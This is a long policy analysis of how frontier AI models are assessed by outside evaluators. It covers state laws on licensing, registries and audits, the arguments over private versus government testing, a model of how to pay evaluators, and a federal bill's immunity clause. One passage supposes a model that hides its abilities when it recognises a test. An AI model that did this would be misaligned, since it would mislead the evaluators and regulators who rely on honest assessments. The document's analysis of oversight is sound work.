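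This narrows the ban. An auditor checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires would have to register. Without registering, METR could probably keep testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, because that isn't a check of controls required by state law.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of its procedures, including the basis for any claim that they are accurate. It doesn't have to pass a test, and the act gives the agency no explicit ground for rejecting an applicant. This is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act, under which a government official would judge an applicant's methods before granting a licence.

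The stricter rules govern the auditor's work. An auditor may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the same client. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the matter under audit. Its report must describe any gaps in its access, and it must keep its evidence for at least ten years.

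One of the rules became weaker before enactment. The 2025 version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The signed version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating with the company as soon as they finish.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of these. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it passes the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The agency can investigate other auditors itself, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General, but it must first give them a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who report it.

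The registry could be expensive for a small profession. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system, but they could cover nearly all of it. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would owe $100,000 a year.

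AB 1405 and SB 813 are loosely connected. AB 1405's registry is compulsory for compliance auditors, while designation as an IVO under SB 813 is an optional mark of expertise in assessing risk. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor but doesn't require it to conduct compliance audits, and an IVO that never did so would apparently not have to join the registry. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 passed, but the final act drops that condition. The agency has to finish its IVO rules a year before the registry has to open.

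Neither law requires an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that the state had tried several times, without success, to require independent AI audits. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the enacted law does not. Miranda Bogen, CDT's chief technologist, told CIO Dive that she saw the new system as a first step towards "more required or expected audits". OpenAI called the two laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

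### Ohio's licensing bill

Ohio's HB 628 resembles the FRONTIER Act more closely than anything California passed. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the state Attorney General could license an IVO after finding that it had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The FRONTIER Act repeats both conditions in nearly the same words. Both probably draw on the model that Fathom promotes, since the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists Fathom's Lauren Wilson as a witness for the bill at a hearing on 11 March.

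The Ohio bill is more precise than the federal one about what a licence covers. An applicant would have to name the risks it wants to verify and, for each, propose a definition of acceptable mitigation with measurable targets. The Attorney General could license the applicant for some of those risks and not others, so a firm licensed only for cybersecurity could not use its licence to assess biological weapons risks.

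An IVO could also start using new methods as soon as it notified the Attorney General, who would have six months to object or ask questions. This would let an IVO improve its tests quickly, but also use weaker ones for half a year.

The licence in Ohio's H.B. 628 would work more like a designation. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note* explains that no organisation would have to obtain a licence and no developer would have to seek verification. An unlicensed evaluator could run the same tests, but only a licensed one could give its client the bill's main benefit, a presumption against liability in court.

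Ohio's presumption is much stronger than California's abandoned one, though they share a name. It applies if the model was verified when the injury happened and the injury came from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and had verified. The plaintiff must then prove that the defendant engaged in conduct on a fixed list and that this conduct caused the injury. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The list includes reckless or intentional misconduct, misleading the IVO, hiding newly found risks from it and failing to carry out the corrections it ordered.

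The list does not include ordinary carelessness. Suppose a hospital uses verified software to calculate drug doses, and the developer carelessly misses an error that harms a patient. Evidence of that carelessness would have rebutted California's 2025 presumption. In Ohio the patient would lose, however strong the evidence, unless the developer had also been reckless or had broken one of its obligations to the IVO. Ohio's presumption therefore comes close to immunity from negligence claims for a developer that cooperates fully with its IVO.

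The bill doesn't specify who may use the presumption. A company that deploys a verified model could rely on it, and an IVO sued over a careless verification might try to as well. The drafters probably didn't intend IVOs to use it, because most of the listed misconduct involves deceiving or disobeying an IVO. Still, an IVO that succeeded would have a form of evaluator immunity that the bill doesn't mention.

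If a verified model caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, the Attorney General would have to revoke the IVO's licence, but could instead give it a chance to fix the problem if the public interest required that. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill has no exception for an IVO whose client ignored its warnings.

The bill leaves most of the conflict rules for IVOs to the Attorney General, who would have to require them to report their funding and audit their own boards. It is far more specific about the advisory council that could take over the licensing work. Council members could not hold shares in AI companies, except through funds, and could not work for a developer or an IVO for a year after leaving. The bill does not set similar limits for IVO staff, though they would have been easy to add.

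HB 628 is unlikely to become law in its present form. Trau (2026) reported on 9 November that Ohio legislators would probably pass no AI regulation before their December deadline. Any bill not passed by the end of the session would have to start again in 2027.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois required audits without first deciding who was qualified to do them. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 315 requires frontier developers above a revenue threshold to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The California Assembly committee's summary of the bill, written shortly before Pritzker signed it, puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

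The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report covers nearly the same topics as the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act, which would displace the Illinois law. The developer publishes a high-level summary of the findings, and the state Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the full report.

The law relies heavily on disclosure to address independence. The auditor's report must explain how the firm manages conflicts of interest and list any conflicts its staff have. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing that doesn't yet have a settled meaning for AI.

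*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Four California business groups had made a similar complaint when they opposed AB 1405, calling the field "virtually non-existent". The objection has some merit because, although METR and Apollo Research know how to test models, checking a company's records against its legal duties is closer to an accountant's work, and few organisations have experience of both. However, a legal requirement creates paying customers, which California's voluntary system can't guarantee prospective auditors.

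### How the states compare

Virginia has postponed its decision until a legislative commission finishes the study that HB 797 and its companion, SB 384, require. Connecticut plans a pilot instead of a permanent system. The proposal is HB 5222, though TechNet's letter to the California Assembly committee places the pilot in a different bill, SB 5.

| | Licence, registry or neither | Voluntary or compulsory | Legal protection | Independence rule | Reviewing body |
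|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Designation | Voluntary | None; an audit counts as evidence | No control by the assessed company; no fees that depend on results | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Registry | Compulsory for auditors who check compliance with state law | None | No impairing interests; no auditing of own work; limits on recent employees | Government Operations Agency; accountancy board for accountants |
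| Ohio HB 628 (pending) | Licence, but only for verification that brings legal protection | Voluntary | Strong presumption for developers and deployers, possibly also evaluators | Must demonstrate independence from the AI industry | Attorney General, who can delegate to an advisory council |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Neither | Compulsory yearly audit for large frontier developers | None in the Assembly committee's summary | Auditor discloses conflicts of interest | Attorney General and emergency agency can read audit reports |
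| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 (enacted study) | Neither yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Legislative commission conducts the study |

None of the measures in the table makes the state's auditor responsible for judging whether evaluators are independent, as the FRONTIER Act would do with the GAO. Ohio's bill comes closest, because it would require the Attorney General to consult the Auditor of State, an elected official who audits public bodies, about the size and membership of the advisory council. Each IVO would also send the auditor its annual report, including any change in funding or governance that might call its independence into question. But the auditor would not have to check that information, investigate an IVO or report to legislators. The bill sets aside part of the licence fees for "auditing of licensed independent verification organizations" but does not assign that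 work to anyone.

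## The cases for and against licensing private evaluators

People who agree that outsiders should check frontier models disagree about who should do it. Some want governments to license private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would. Others want private evaluators to work without licences, or want government staff to test the most dangerous models themselves.

### The case for licensing

Hadfield and Clark (2023) set out the main theory behind licensing in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.

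Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures are bad at turning a goal, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists, into technical tests. Governments have therefore tended to leave the details to standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. That works when everyone wants the same thing, as in 1836, when a private institute wrote standards to keep riverboat boilers from exploding. But people disagree about how much danger to accept for a useful AI model, and Hadfield and Clark think an accountable government should decide.

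They propose a "regulatory market", which would work in this order:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number (a maximum accident rate) or as a principle (no unjustified discrimination).
2. Private bodies apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. The government requires AI companies to hire a licensed body, but lets each company choose which one and switch later.
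4. The licensed bodies compete for clients on cost and efficiency.
5. The government measures the results, and suspends, restricts or revokes the licence of any body whose clients fall short.

An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government, not the companies, takes the first step of deciding what companies must achieve.

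Hadfield and Clark want evaluators to compete so that investors will put money into better tests. An evaluator that found a cheaper way to meet the government's standard would win clients, and the profits might tempt engineers to leave AI companies and start their own evaluators. They doubt that governments would invent better tests even if they could hire the engineers, because this "is just not what the public sector is good at."

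In one proposed application of the idea, to biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults. A panel of experts would license red teams whose work "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to make certain toxins. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its view as it saw more evaluations. It might later add specific measurements or further requirements to this principle.

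The FRONTIER Act follows much of this plan but departs from its first step. It lets IVOs decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, the kind of decision Hadfield and Clark did not want private firms to make.

Fathom's version is voluntary. In 2025 Fathom's *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate* proposed that a state or federal government set safety goals and authorise independent verification organisations to write the technical criteria. Companies could apply for a "gold standard" seal, and a state could encourage them to do so by adding protection from lawsuits. Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tested consumer products such as smoke alarms throughout the twentieth century, as a precedent. It also expects states to recognise one another's systems, roughly as they recognise driving licences.

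More recently, Fathom has described the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. In the 2025 version, an IVO would have both written the detailed criteria and tested companies against them, so it could have written easier criteria to attract more clients.

Some AI companies also support licensing. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework calls for standards, licensing and pooled funding for evaluators, along with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't easily cover frontier AI risk today because they have no trusted outside assessment on which to base a price, and that the FRONTIER Act should help provide one.

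### Why supporters want a licence and not a list

Developers can use a public list of evaluators to see whom they can hire. Licensing also lets the government punish an evaluator by revoking its licence, because the evaluator then loses all the work that requires one.

Suppose an evaluator has five clients that each pay $4 million a year, and one threatens to leave unless it gets a favourable report. If the evaluator refuses, it keeps $16 million a year. If it gives in, it keeps $20 million unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it keeps nothing. Refusing earns more on average if the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

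The threat of revocation would give an evaluator with two clients a financial reason to refuse only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%. It would give an evaluator with one client no such reason, because refusing would already lose it all its income. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where the FRONTIER Act's licensing duty would apply to only a handful of developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not support a competitive market. They also hoped that a government could supervise five or ten evaluators instead of 1,000 AI companies, but this is no less work when there are about as many evaluators as developers.

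A further objection concerns step five. Most of Hadfield and Clark's examples involve results that a government can count, such as car accidents or illegal bank transactions. A government can't rank evaluators by how many catastrophes their clients have caused, because it hopes they will all have zero. An evaluator that did no useful work could have the same record as an excellent one for years. The government would have to judge the evaluators' methods instead, but Hadfield and Clark argue for a market partly on the grounds that governments are bad at that.

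Hadfield and Clark's best reply is that governments can run their own checks on a sample of approved models. For drones, they suggest that officials try to break into software that a private regulator has approved. The same approach could expose a careless AI evaluator before anyone is hurt. But the government would then need its own expert testers, and Hadfield and Clark accept that their system would only reduce the difficulty of recruiting them.

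They also name two cases in which governments relied on others' judgement and checked it too little. No government body formally supervised the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far too little money to oversee Boeing properly before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. A government that licensed AI evaluators and then neglected them could easily repeat the mistake.

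### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing think it is too early for governments to license evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

Licensing would likely keep good evaluators out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm would have to pay the full cost of applying before it earned anything from the compulsory assessments. A large accounting firm could absorb that cost, but a nonprofit with 20 researchers might not be able to, even if it was better at finding dangerous abilities. Tech Policy Press notes that many assessors are small. In its report on AVERI's January launch, Fortune (2026) also described finding enough qualified auditors as a challenge.

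Licensed firms would have a reason to defend strict entry rules, which would protect them from competition. They would also meet licensing officials often and know more about testing than the officials do. The likely result is what economists call regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they regulate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about the June draft of the federal bill. But it didn't reject the idea of private evaluators, which it thought could protect companies from officials who used unfounded safety claims to block politically disfavoured developers.

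Another free-market group worries about the evaluators' own power. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* compares the private certifiers in an early version of that bill with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA grew out of voluntary associations and gradually gained the power to make and enforce rules. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA had exceeded its authority by expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight.

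The comparison is weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because an IVO could only make recommendations and report dangers, while the Secretary of Commerce would issue any order. It applies better to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, which would let governments authorise private regulators to collect fines.

Official approval could also slow down the science. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a researcher discovered that a new model hides its abilities when it recognises a test, an unlicensed evaluator could change its tests that week, but a licensed one would first have to consider whether the new tests fit the plan that officials approved. It could lose its licence if it departed seriously from that plan. Keeping the old tests would also be risky, because the FRONTIER Act would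 revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete.

Supporters can reply that the rules could allow faster changes, as Ohio's bill would. Competing IVOs would also use different methods, so one bad test wouldn't become the national standard. This protection depends on having several IVOs, which the entry barriers make less likely.

### False assurance

A licence might also make people trust an assessment more than they should. A hospital that buys an AI model may see that a federally licensed organisation assessed it and assume it is safe for patients, even if the assessment covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

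The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

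These warnings imply that a useful assessment has to examine the ways a system is likely to cause harm, include the harms that ordinary people suffer, and be able to produce results that the company dislikes.

The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions better than others. The developer couldn't stop an unfavorable report from reaching the government, but the assessment wouldn't cover most of the harms people face in daily life, such as being unfairly rejected for a job. A narrow assessment can still be useful if readers know what it leaves out.

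AVERI's proposed "AI Assurance Levels", described in Fortune, grade the assessment rather than the assessor. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like what AI companies allow now. An investor who saw "Level 1" on a report would know not to rely on it too heavily, whoever wrote it.

### Alternatives to a licence

Some opponents of licensing support lighter oversight, such as registration or accreditation. Registration would identify evaluators without requiring an official to judge their methods. Accreditation goes further by having an expert body check evaluators' competence, but those without its approval can still work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now either test their own models or choose who does.

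Accreditation also has commercial supporters. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, a critique of a White House deal on AI. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from wider use of accreditation, but her question is fair.

The idea of professional licensing predates the current bills. A 2024 report from the NTIA, a technology policy office in the Commerce Department, included a call for "professional licensure" of AI auditors, with ethical standards and peer review. Individuals would hold the licences, as accountants and doctors do, and could take them to a new firm, so this approach might be less of a barrier to new organisations.

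Governments could also give researchers a right to test models and publish what they find. If 50 university groups were looking for faults, a developer couldn't protect itself by choosing one lenient evaluator. New groups could try methods that no official had approved.

The main objection to letting many research groups test models is that it works badly for the most dangerous tests. A developer can't safely give 50 groups a version of its model that will answer questions about pathogens. Someone would have to decide which researchers were trustworthy, and that decision would be a kind of licence. Researchers also choose what to study, so nobody would be responsible for finishing a full assessment before a deadline. The weakness of accreditation is that a developer that wanted an easy report could hire an unaccredited evaluator, unless the law or its customers required an accredited one.

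Opponents can answer that governments should restrict only the few tests that need secrecy. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since unlicensed evaluators could still test models and publish their findings. But developers' money and attention would probably go to the assessments the law required.

### The case for government testing

Supporters of government testing argue that if a test missed a model's ability to help with a biological attack, most of the victims would be people who had never used the model or bought anything from its developer. The tests can also involve secrets that a government wouldn't want to share with a private firm, such as which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Governments don't usually leave comparable work to companies that depend on pleasing their clients.

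In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared audits in eight American industries and one European one, including aviation, medical software, accounting, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They rated each industry low, medium or high on up to seven conditions, such as the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking companies' claims and the sensitivity of the information. They then ranked the industries by how much public bodies took part in designing audits, gathering evidence, judging it and overseeing private auditors.

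Public bodies tended to do more where the dangers, uncertainty, secrecy and cost of checking were high, and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, they were heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors gathered and judged the evidence, while the public body judged only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues used this pattern to divide up AI testing. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests for critical risks when those tests require access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. Private firms could check companies' management and security, and run simpler tests based only on a model's answers. Public bodies could also appoint private specialists for the critical tests, which would bring in outside skill without letting the developer choose the tester.

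The comparison shows who does the auditing in each industry, but not whether the auditing works, which Stein and colleagues say they did not measure. Their account of aviation is also in tension with Hadfield and Clark's, since aviation has heavy public involvement and the FAA still failed to oversee Boeing properly.

Stein and colleagues counted low ratings as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, then averaged them. Accounting and radio devices scored 1.43, finance 1.5, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI's possible scores ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could belong near finance or above nuclear cybersecurity. The comparison supports direct government testing much more strongly if AI's risks turn out to be near the top of that range.

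### Pay, speed and political pressure

Stein and colleagues estimate that government testing in a country like the United States might need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They scaled the audit staff in other industries to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The nuclear cybersecurity comparison gave 1,250 to 2,000 people, aviation 600 to 900, and medical devices only 100 to 200. These results vary so widely that "hundreds" is little more than a guess, and the researchers themselves call the estimates rough.

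The first practical objection to government testing is that good testers would be hard to hire, because AI companies can almost certainly pay them far more than a civil service salary. Stein and colleagues also describe public bodies' resources as "inflexible", which would matter if three developers released new models in the same month.

A government that does its own testing without published rules could use the results against a company for political reasons or get them wrong. The United States had an example of this political risk in June 2026, when, according to the Cato Institute, the government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two new Anthropic models. The order followed a disputed evaluation of an alleged safety weakness. Because the order was complex, Anthropic suspended the models for all customers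 to make sure it complied.

Supporters of government testing have reasonable answers to some of these objections. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit people who can test frontier models. Published standards and a right of appeal would make it harder to misuse a test result. A private licensing system wouldn't remove politics, because officials would still decide who got a licence and who lost one.

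A government could also judge the evidence without running every test. Tech Policy Press points to medicine, where drug companies conduct clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. Judging the evidence still takes expertise, and technical specialists make up more than 70% of the agency's audit teams, according to Stein and colleagues. The European think tank interface wants governments to support private evaluators with grants and competitions while building their own testing capacity. Similarly, the June draft of the federal bill would have had CAISI both test models and supervise licensed IVOs.

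### A model of how to pay evaluators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model that combines licensing with government testing. It examines whether a government could pay private evaluators in a way that makes careful testing profitable.

The model has 50 evaluators, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the payments. Each evaluator first chooses between careful testing, which costs one unit more, and careless testing. In the main example, a careful evaluator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one never catches any.

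The companies are racing for a large prize, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. They see how careful their evaluator is before they act, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the evaluator is careful. In the main example, the government or the evaluator slows a company it catches skipping safety work to half the speed of a safe one. Evaluators and companies gradually copy whichever of their peers are earning more.

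Bova and colleagues compared three ways of paying evaluators. A flat payment goes to every evaluator that takes part. A bounty goes only to an evaluator that catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" also goes to every evaluator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that an evaluator missed unsafe behaviour.

The table gives the evaluators' profits when the payment is 1.2 units and companies are safe only in front of a careful evaluator.

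| Payment | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

Flat payments fail because careful and careless evaluators earn the same, and careless work costs less. Bounties for catching unsafe companies also fail. A careful evaluator deters its companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and can't recover its costs. Evaluators then learn to be careless, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a careful evaluator whose companies are behaving safely never collects it.

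The vigilant incentive works because it pays for deterrence. A careful evaluator keeps its money when its companies are safe, while a careless one loses the payment when the government discovers what it missed. If *c* is the extra cost of careful testing and *p* is the chance that a careless evaluator catches an unsafe company, the payment *g* has to satisfy:

*g* > *c* / (1 − *p*²)

When careless evaluators catch no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of 1. If they caught half of them by luck, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33, because careless evaluators would sometimes keep the money.

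A licensing office that rated evaluators by the number of faults they reported would unintentionally create a bounty. Bova and colleagues warn against such reputation systems, and add that bounties could tempt evaluators to exaggerate. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke an IVO's licence after a missed failure is closer to the vigilant incentive. But developers would hire the IVOs, so careful testing would be profitable only if developers were willing to pay for it.

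The threat could also scare evaluators away. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that few firms would want a business that one missed fault might destroy. They mostly avoid the problem by assuming in their model that evaluators are willing to take part. In practice, the government might have to offer more, such as higher pay or immunity.

### How far to trust the model

Bova and colleagues also compared the private market with a government that tested every company itself and was always careful. The government was better at preventing unsafe behaviour, but the private market was better at avoiding what they call overregulation, which means slowing companies down when the benefits of speed outweigh the risks. Private evaluators stopped investing in careful tests when those tests no longer changed companies' behaviour, while the government kept testing carefully.

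Bova and colleagues treat that as an advantage of the market. It is less attractive for catastrophic risks, because private evaluators could give up on the companies hardest to deter. Bova and colleagues found that overregulation stops mattering much once the harm to outsiders is large enough. In that case, the government's better record on unsafe behaviour should probably count for more than the market's restraint.

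The results depend on several strong assumptions:

- Companies can see how careful an evaluator is before they decide how to behave.
- The government can discover unsafe behaviour that an evaluator missed, and can take back the payment.
- Evaluators and companies don't collude.
- There are many evaluators and companies, which learn by imitating successful ones.

The assumption about the government is the most demanding. Bova and colleagues say their system needs officials who understand the latest AI systems and can monitor companies independently. A government with such officials can license evaluators sensibly or do much of the testing itself. Without them, the vigilant payment becomes a flat payment, and careless evaluators outcompete careful ones.

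The paper is also theoretical and has no data from real evaluators. It gives a good reason to distrust flat payments and bounties, because its argument against them is simple and doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. It gives much weaker support for the claim that a private market would balance safety and innovation better than a government.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether a government can tell a good evaluator from a bad one before a disaster. Officials could find out by secretly putting known faults into test versions of a model and seeing which evaluators found them. If the results predicted how well evaluators did on real models, a licence would indicate competence and the threat to revoke it would be credible. Otherwise, officials would mostly be granting licences for good paperwork.

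Nobody knows how many competent evaluators would apply for a licence. With ten, developers would have a real choice and the government could revoke a licence without causing a crisis, but having only two would confirm opponents' fears about entry barriers. The number depends partly on how evaluators are paid and how often they skew their findings to keep a client. Other industries offer better evidence than AI on how often that happens.

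The two sides also differ in how well they expect government to test AI. Hadfield and Clark expect public bodies to struggle to invent new tests, while supporters of government testing think enough money and legal access would solve most of the problem. The success of Britain's institute is encouraging for government testing, but one example doesn't show that the United States could hire hundreds of testers and protect them from political pressure.

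Finally, people disagree about how dangerous the models are. Someone who expects AI accidents to be about as harmful as faulty radio equipment has little reason to want a government laboratory, or perhaps even licensed evaluators. But people who think a single model could help kill thousands will accept slower releases and higher costs to have officials check it directly.

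## What the FRONTIER Act's immunity clause covers

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs immunity. It takes up about two pages of the bill, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office leaves it out. Most of the section's wording is copied from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act), a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products used in pandemics.

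### Whom the clause protects

In the July bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO is immune from a claim if:

- it held a licence at the time of its assessment;
- it had assessed the frontier model involved;
- the claim is for a loss arising from, or relating to, "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of that model.

An IVO that loses its licence in 2030 keeps its immunity for an assessment it carried out in 2029, even if it lost the licence because that assessment was so bad. An evaluator that tests a model before getting a licence has no immunity for that test.

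The clause covers all such claims under federal and state law. It gives immunity from suit as well as liability, so a court should end the case before the IVO has spent years defending its work. The bill doesn't define "loss", but the PREP Act uses the same phrase, "all claims for loss", and defines "loss" to include death, physical and mental injury, property damage and lost business. A court would probably read the FRONTIER Act just as broadly.

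The immunity depends on which organisation the plaintiff sues and which model caused the harm, not on what the organisation did wrong. If a licensed accounting firm also advised a developer on computer security, and its careless advice let terrorists steal a model and use it in an attack, the firm could claim immunity because it had assessed the model. The licensing rules might forbid such side work, but a firm that broke them would still fit the wording of the clause.

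It is less clear when an IVO has "assessed" a model, because an assessment reviews the developer's framework and safeguards as a whole. If an IVO reports in March, the developer releases a new model in April and an attack follows in May, the victims could argue that the IVO never assessed the new model. The IVO would answer that the framework it reviewed applies to all the developer's frontier models. But if it faced revocation over the same model, it would want to argue that it had not assessed that model.

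### The exception for willful misconduct

Only people who suffered serious physical injury, and the representatives of people who were injured or died, can sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe. They must show that the IVO's willful misconduct proximately caused the harm, meaning that the link was close enough for the law to hold the IVO responsible. This exception to the immunity does not cover someone who lost a factory or suffered severe psychological trauma but no physical injury.

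The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42 § 247d–6d*. The IVO must have acted, or failed to act:

1. intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
2. knowingly, without legal or factual justification;
3. in disregard of a known or obvious risk, so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

The plaintiff has to prove all three. Under the definition, this standard is stricter than negligence or recklessness. An IVO that suspected its biology tests were worthless and signed the report anyway, without caring whether it was right, would probably be reckless but not liable.

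The third element fits AI catastrophes badly, because a catastrophe can be unlikely even when a model is unacceptably dangerous. Suppose an IVO hides a flaw that creates a 5% chance of a mass-casualty attack. Most people would call that risk appalling, but the IVO could argue that harm was never highly likely to outweigh the benefit, because there was a 95% chance of no attack. The victims could reply that a court should consider how large the harm would be, or that a false report has no benefit to weigh. The wording seems to favour the IVO, because it depends on the probability that harm will outweigh the benefit.

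### Getting a claim through court

The plaintiff must prove both the misconduct and its causal role by clear and convincing evidence, the same high standard as in Ohio's bill. Causation could be harder to prove. An IVO can't stop a developer from releasing a model, so the plaintiff would have to show that an honest report would have changed what happened, for example because the developer might have fixed the flaw or the Secretary of Commerce might have issued an emergency order. If the developer had ignored the IVO's earlier warnings, the IVO could argue that the developer would have ignored another.

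Plaintiffs can bring these claims only in federal court. The judge would start with the law of the state where the misconduct happened, including that state's rules on when to apply another state's law. If an IVO wrote a false report in California and people died in Ohio, the judge would start with California law.

Plaintiffs also have to get past a motion to dismiss before discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. In ruling on the motion, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, but they must be enough to make the claim plausible. Most of the evidence of what an IVO's staff knew is in emails and test logs, which plaintiffs can't yet demand. They would have to rely on the redacted public report and perhaps a whistleblower or the results of a government investigation.

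An IVO also has a complete defence if it acted consistently with its obligations under section 5 and with all of the Under Secretary's applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations. It has then not committed willful misconduct "as a matter of law", which means a judge can decide the point without a jury if the facts are clear. This would protect an IVO that used an officially recommended test knowing that it missed some dangers, as long as the IVO was honest about them in its report. An IVO that lied would lose the defence, because section 5 forbids knowing misrepresentations. It still wouldn't be automatically liable, since the plaintiff has to prove the three elements.

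### The pandemic law behind the clause

Congress passed the PREP Act to encourage companies to supply vaccines, drugs and medical devices quickly in a public health emergency. The Secretary of Health and Human Services declares which products it covers. The companies that make and distribute those products, and the people who administer them, then have legal immunity. Maglio (2026), a trial lawyer who opposes the immunity, points out in *Restoring Remedies for Serious Vaccine Injuries* that the COVID-19 declaration now runs to the end of 2029, so it would cover a clinic's careless vaccination that December.

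At least one court has read the PREP Act's immunity broadly. Trial, a magazine for trial lawyers, describes a New York case over a swine flu vaccination allegedly given without a parent's informed consent. An appeals court held that the act barred the plaintiff's negligence and battery claims against the county health department.

Claims under the willful misconduct exception are rare. The D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, called the exception "a distinct, limited cause of action". Judge Millett (2026), in *Sookra v. Pfizer Inc*, wrote for the same court in July 2026 and discussed the only three cases it knew of:

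- *Zelig*: a judge dismissed the claim in 2021 after the plaintiff failed to oppose the motion to dismiss.
- *Watts*: a judge dismissed the claim because the federal government was immune, then withdrew the decision so that a three-judge panel could rule. Millett doesn't give the panel's decision.
- *Sookra*: the parents of a 14-year-old girl sued after she died four months after a COVID-19 vaccination. The appeals court revived their claim because the PREP Act requires three judges to consider a motion to dismiss, and only one had done so.

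Millett mentions no plaintiff who has won damages, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the same exception against an IVO. But three cases are too few to show how hard the definition is to meet, and the rulings Millett describes mostly concern procedure and the government's own immunity.

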